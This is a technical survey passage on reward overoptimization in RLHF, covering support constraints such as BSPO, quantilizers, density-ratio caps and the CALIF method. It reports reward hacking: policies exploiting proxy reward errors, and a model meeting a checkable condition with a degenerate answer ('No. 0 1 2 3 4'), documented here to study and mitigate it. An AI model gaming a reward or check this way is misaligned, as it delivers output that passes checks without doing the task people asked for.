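The basic RDPO method uses only a KL penalty, and its guarantee requires all-policy coverage. Viano and colleagues prove that adding a chi-squared term weakens this requirement to single-policy coverage. However, the chi-squared version requires the data to come from the reference policy, while the basic theorem allows data from any policy.

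They also found that the chi-squared term can make training numerically unstable. The likely cause is the length of the responses. If training makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, $\log z$ is only 9.5, but $z$ is about 13,800. Small changes to the probabilities of many tokens can therefore make the chi-squared term dominate the loss, while the KL term stays moderate.

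## Restricting the policy to responses the reward data cover

KL and chi-squared penalties both discourage raising a response's probability, even if labelers have rated that response thousands of times. A support constraint instead forbids responses that the reward data don't cover and lets the policy assign any probabilities to the rest without penalty.

### Matching a distribution or staying within its support

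Suppose labelers rated many responses from an earlier PPO policy, so that response B makes up 5% of the reward data even though the reference model rarely produces it. No labeler has seen response C. A language model fitted to the reward data still gives C a small probability, say one in a million, because language models give every response a nonzero probability.

| Response | Reference probability | Fitted reward-data probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
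|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1% | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 8 | −2 |

A KL or chi-squared penalty on distance from the reference cannot hold back C without holding back B even more. At any finite penalty weight, the policy's average true reward falls below the reference's average of zero.

A KL penalty measured from the reward data does better. The best $\beta$ is about 0.7, which gives B a probability of 46% and C 5%, for an average true reward of 0.81. A larger $\beta$ leaves too much probability on A, and a smaller one shifts too much to C.

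A support constraint could forbid every response with a fitted probability below one in 10,000. That removes C, and the policy can then always give B and earn 2. This policy is 6.9 nats from the reference and 3.0 nats from the reward data, but the constraint doesn't limit either distance. The developer also doesn't need to know how wrong C's score is. However, the constraint would exclude C even if C really were worth 8.

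### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of earlier actions and can't try new ones. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, explain why this often fails. Many methods estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. If the value network overrates an action that never appears in the record, the mistake raises the estimated value of every action that leads to it. In a simulated running task, adding more data of the same kind didn't solve the problem.

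One remedy is to keep the policy close to the distribution of recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues object that this is too restrictive. If the recorded actions are nearly random, a policy close to them must also act nearly at random, even when the record clearly shows which actions work best. They propose allowing every policy in the set

$$\Pi_\epsilon=\{\pi:\ \pi(a|s)=0\ \text{ whenever }\ \mu(a|s)<\epsilon\},$$

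where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action and $\mu$ is the distribution of recorded actions. They prove that the gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value is eventually at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\,C(\Pi)\,\delta+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\Big].$$

The discount $\gamma < 1$ gives later rewards less weight. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the recorded situations, $\delta$ is the error in the value estimates for allowed actions, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the loss from excluding better policies. Lowering $\epsilon$ allows more policies, which reduces $\alpha$ but raises $C$.

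At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front is 9,900, so small errors can cause large losses in performance over a long task. Errors don't build up this way for a chatbot that gives one response and then receives one score, but a response outside the data can still mistakenly get a high score.

Because the distribution of recorded actions is unknown, Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR, applies the threshold indirectly. It takes small samples of the policy's actions and the recorded ones, and measures the distance between them using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With only about four or five actions per sample, MMD mostly reflects whether the policy's actions fall within the support, rather than how often each occurs. BEAR learned well from random, mediocre and expert recordings. With a KL divergence in place of MMD, it still did well in some cases, such as on expert recordings, but did worse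 on mediocre ones even after careful tuning.

Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation for BEAR's success. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) found that the weight on BEAR's constraint kept rising during training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied it. BEAR was in effect using an ordinary penalty with a large weight, and fixing that weight worked slightly better. In *BRAC+* (2021), KL generally beat MMD, which failed badly on recordings that mixed mediocre and expert behavior because it gave low penalties to actions outside the data.

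These results are evidence against using MMD to measure support, but not against using a threshold. A language model computes an explicit probability for every token, so a developer can apply a threshold to those probabilities without MMD.

### How BSPO works

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies such a threshold to RLHF in a method called behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). The paper treats writing a response as a series of decisions, where the situation $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action $a$ is the next token. It can then describe the reward data by a next-token distribution $\mu(a|s)$, which a language model can learn even though the data contain only a few responses to each prompt. A token is supported if $\mu(a|s)>0$, and a response is unsupported if it contains any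 unsupported token.

The reward model supplies this distribution. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer, which predicts tokens, with one that produces a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers, or heads, and call the result ScoreLM. It minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)-\alpha\log\mu(a|s),$$

averaged over the reward data, with $\alpha=0.01$. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary reward models of the same three sizes, and the second head added almost no memory or computation.

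BSPO then changes how training estimates the value of a token. The ordinary value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the policy can expect after choosing $a$ and continuing as usual. A Bellman operator is a rule for updating such values from the values one step later, and BSPO uses

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if }\mu(a|s)>0,\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

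Here $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, and $Q_{\min}$ is a lower bound on every possible value. Each update shrinks the difference between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its size, so repeated updates converge to a single answer.

BSPO's penalty on values outside the data can also lower the value of a supported token if the policy might later choose an unsupported one. Dai and colleagues describe the penalty as not affecting values inside the data, but their theorems support a narrower claim. Suppose that after a supported token, the policy stays within the data 90% of the time and earns a reward of 2. The other 10% of the time, it picks an unsupported token and earns a proxy reward of 8. Ignoring discounting, the supported token's ordinary value is 2.6, but BSPO values it at 0.3 with a floor of −15, the setting in their main experiments. If the policy leaves the data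 1% of the time, the values are 2.06 and 1.83, and if it never leaves, both are 2.

BSPO leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged only if the policy already avoids unsupported tokens. In theory, one exact improvement step produces such a policy, and further steps improve it until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens. PPO takes many small steps instead, so early in training BSPO also lowers the values of supported tokens that tend to lead to unsupported ones. This effect fades as the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, whereas an uncertainty penalty keeps lowering the score of any response whose reward is at all uncertain.

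The pseudo-code for BSPO also includes an ordinary penalty on KL divergence from the initial policy, with its own weight. Caution and closeness to the starting model therefore have separate controls. However, Dai and colleagues give no value for the KL weight in their list of settings, so it is hard to judge how much the penalty contributed.

### Tests of BSPO

Dai and colleagues first checked whether unsupported tokens indicate reward errors. They collected responses generated during ordinary PPO training, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and tested whether the proxy and a gold model scored the same response higher. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. In two more runs, agreement was 71.6% and 74.8% for supported responses, and 62.3% and 59.0%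 for unsupported ones.

Part of the gap between supported and unsupported responses may come from when in training they were produced. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and by then the policy had also been optimized more against the proxy's mistakes. Comparing the two kinds of response at the same stage of training would show how much of the gap comes from support alone.

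In the main experiments, the gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 57,000 preference pairs. The researchers used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples. The policy was Alpaca-7B. BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than that of any baseline. The baselines were PPO with and without a KL penalty, two ensembles of four reward models, and a method that holds the proxy reward near the point where overoptimization previously began. That last method kept the proxy reward steady, but the gold reward still changed.

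Unsupported tokens became much more frequent when the baselines overoptimized, but stayed rare under BSPO. Dai and colleagues also tested the KL penalty at several weights. With the penalty, gold reward began to fall at KL divergences where BSPO's was still rising. This fits the example in which the best policy was 6.9 nats from the reference. A distance limit tight enough to exclude the nearest bad response also excludes good responses that are farther away.

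BSPO still improved steadily when the researchers flipped 15% of the proxy's training labels and when they switched to the smaller AlpacaFarm dataset. In a test without a gold model, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original preferences and had GPT-4o compare checkpoints. The table shows how often each checkpoint beat the initial model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
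|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst case of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test had no separate KL-penalty baseline, so it can't show whether a well-tuned penalty would have done as well. In other comparisons, BSPO won 74% of the time against DPO and 70% against RPO, which adds a supervised loss to DPO. Neither of those methods generates new responses during training, so BSPO's advantage may come as much from online training as from the support constraint. In the more independent comparison by Ono and colleagues, BSPO was best in only one of six settings.

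### What a token threshold lets through

A softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so BSPO needs a positive threshold to decide which tokens the data cover. Dai and colleagues used $10^{-4}$. Results were similar at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, but the policy improved more slowly at $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$, probably because $10^{-3}$ excludes tokens that the data cover and $10^{-7}$ admits tokens that they don't.

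Small error rates add up over a long response. If tokens below the threshold made up 0.1% of the probability at each position, about 26% of 300-token responses drawn from the fitted distribution would contain at least one such token, and BSPO would count those responses as unsupported.

The opposite mistake, allowing responses the reward data don't cover, is harder to fix. If every token in a 100-token response has a probability of one in 1,000, every token passes the threshold, but the whole response has a probability of $10^{-300}$. Such a response could combine familiar phrases into an argument unlike anything labelers have rated. A threshold of $10^{-4}$ on whole responses would keep density ratios relative to $\mu$ to at most 10,000, and the policy's average reward error would be at most 100 times the root-mean-square error on the reward data. The same threshold on each of 100 tokens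 allows ratios up to $10^{400}$, which gives no useful limit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes instead restricting the distribution of responses in the reward model's internal representation, which it presents as less restrictive than a token-level KL penalty.

Supported responses can also have the wrong score. The proxy disagreed with the gold model on them about a quarter of the time. If a reward model scores lists too highly and some rated answers are lists, a policy could exploit that error while staying entirely within the data. A support constraint doesn't prevent this, because it allows a supported response to have any probability.

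Closeness to the reward data doesn't guarantee agreement among reward models either. Sahoo and colleagues compared three policies, and the reward models disagreed most about the one closest to the average rated response.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward data may not cover any response to an unfamiliar prompt. BSPO cannot reliably detect this, because a language model fitted to the data will almost always give some next token a high probability, even for a question about a subject that labelers never saw. BSPO will then count that token as supported. A developer would need a separate check for unfamiliar prompts.

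The support constraint also doesn't require the policy to keep its pretrained abilities. A policy that always gives B satisfies the constraint even though it has lost A. If the reward data contain no French, the constraint may even push the policy away from answering in French, because French tokens can fall below the threshold. Dai and colleagues didn't test abilities outside the trained task.

### Text that is too predictable

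A token threshold also lets repetitive text through, because once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to each token that repeats it. A 2026 method called CALIF addresses this by setting an upper limit on likelihood as well as a lower one.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with added conditions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The program checks only the condition. DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number condition by answering "No. 0 1 2 3 4," although it explained the subject well when the request didn't include the condition.

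CALIF measures a response's average log-likelihood per token, $\ell$, under the reference policy when the prompt contains only the request. Before training, the reference writes one answer with the conditions in the prompt and one without them. Their log-likelihoods, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, set the limits:

$$r=\begin{cases}r_{\text{check}} & \ell<\ell_0,\\ r_{\text{check}}+0.1 & \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\ \text{ and }\ r_{\text{check}}>0,\\ 0 & \ell>\ell_1.\end{cases}$$

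$r_{\text{check}}$ is the share of conditions that the response meets. A response between the limits that meets no condition gets zero. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating quality from 1 to 10.

| Training reward | Conditions met | Quality | Log-likelihood per token | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program's check only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
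| Check plus a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Rewarding likelihood directly produced long, repetitive answers of even lower quality than with the program's check alone. Both limits were necessary to keep quality at its starting level. BSPO has only the equivalent of a lower limit, applied to each token.

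Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with KL weights from 0 to 0.05. The largest weight restored quality to 3.98, but the policy met only 23.0% of the conditions. CALIF met 28.8% at the same quality. Across five model settings, CALIF raised the share of conditions met from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept average quality at about 4.6. Training on the check alone raised the share to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.5 to 3.0.

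CALIF's results are relevant to BSPO because they show how a policy can exploit a likelihood score that has only a lower limit. However, CALIF doesn't test coverage, because its limits come from the reference policy and its reward comes from a program.

### Capping the density ratio

A developer can also limit how much more likely any response may become. Suppose the policy satisfies $\pi(y|x)\le k\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for every response, and let $L(y)\ge 0$ be any loss, such as the amount by which the proxy overrates $y$. Then

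$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L]=\sum_y\pi(y|x)\,L(y)\;\le\;k\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,L(y)=k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[L].$$

If a cap prevents the policy from making any response more than $k$ times as likely as it is under the reference, the policy's expected loss is at most $k$ times the reference's. This is stricter than a support constraint because it forbids responses the reference never produces and also limits the probability of all others. The bound holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as the reference's average loss is finite. In the earlier heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, the policy was only 0.07 nats from the base model but had made its highest-scoring responses 5 million times as likely, which a cap with a smaller $k$ would prevent.

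The policy gets the highest proxy reward under a cap by giving the top-scoring response $k$ times its reference probability, then doing the same for the next one, until the probabilities sum to 1. This amounts to sampling from the top $1/k$ of the reference's responses in their original proportions. Jessica Taylor proposed such a policy, called a quantilizer, in 2016. *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, where she worked, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 10% of actions and has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the original distribution.

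In the original example with A, B and C, the reference gives B 9.9% and C 0.1%, which together make up the top 10%. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore gives B 99% of the time and C 1%, for an average true reward of 1.96, compared with 0.35 for the best KL penalty. The result depends on the cap, which is $k=10$ here. With $k=100$, C rises to 10% and the average falls to 1.6. With $k=5$, the policy gives A half the time and the average falls to 0.98.

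Best-of-N also caps the density ratio, at N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by exactly $Nu^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of the reference's responses that score lower. Only the top response reaches the cap, whereas a quantilizer reaches it for every response it keeps. With a cap of 10, the average response is at the 95th percentile of proxy reward for a 0.1-quantilizer and at the 91st for best-of-10.

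A cap relative to the reference has the same weakness as the KL and chi-squared penalties. If the reference produces B and C equally rarely, as in this section's first example, the cap lets the policy produce C as often as B. Setting the cap relative to how often each response appears in the reward data fixes this. With $k=20$, the policy can give B almost all the time, but C at most 0.002% of the time. Unlike a simple threshold, this cap rises with how often a response appears in the data. However, it has to apply to whole responses, because separate caps on each decision multiply. With a cap of 10 on each of three decisions, a sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. This may be one reason quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, a weakness MIRI's summary mentions.

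The guarantee also depends on a loss that is never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers give the best guarantee when the proxy can underrate an action by only a limited amount. Without that limit, large underestimates can cancel large overestimates in the reference's average error, and only imitating the reference keeps a guarantee. A developer can avoid this cancellation by averaging the absolute error, but this requires true rewards.

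Carey tested quantilizers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents that maximized the proxy. Only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task did clearly better than a network that imitated all the demonstrations, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than such a network on driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee covers exact sampling from the top fraction, but these networks learned from a limited number of demonstrations and could only approximate it.
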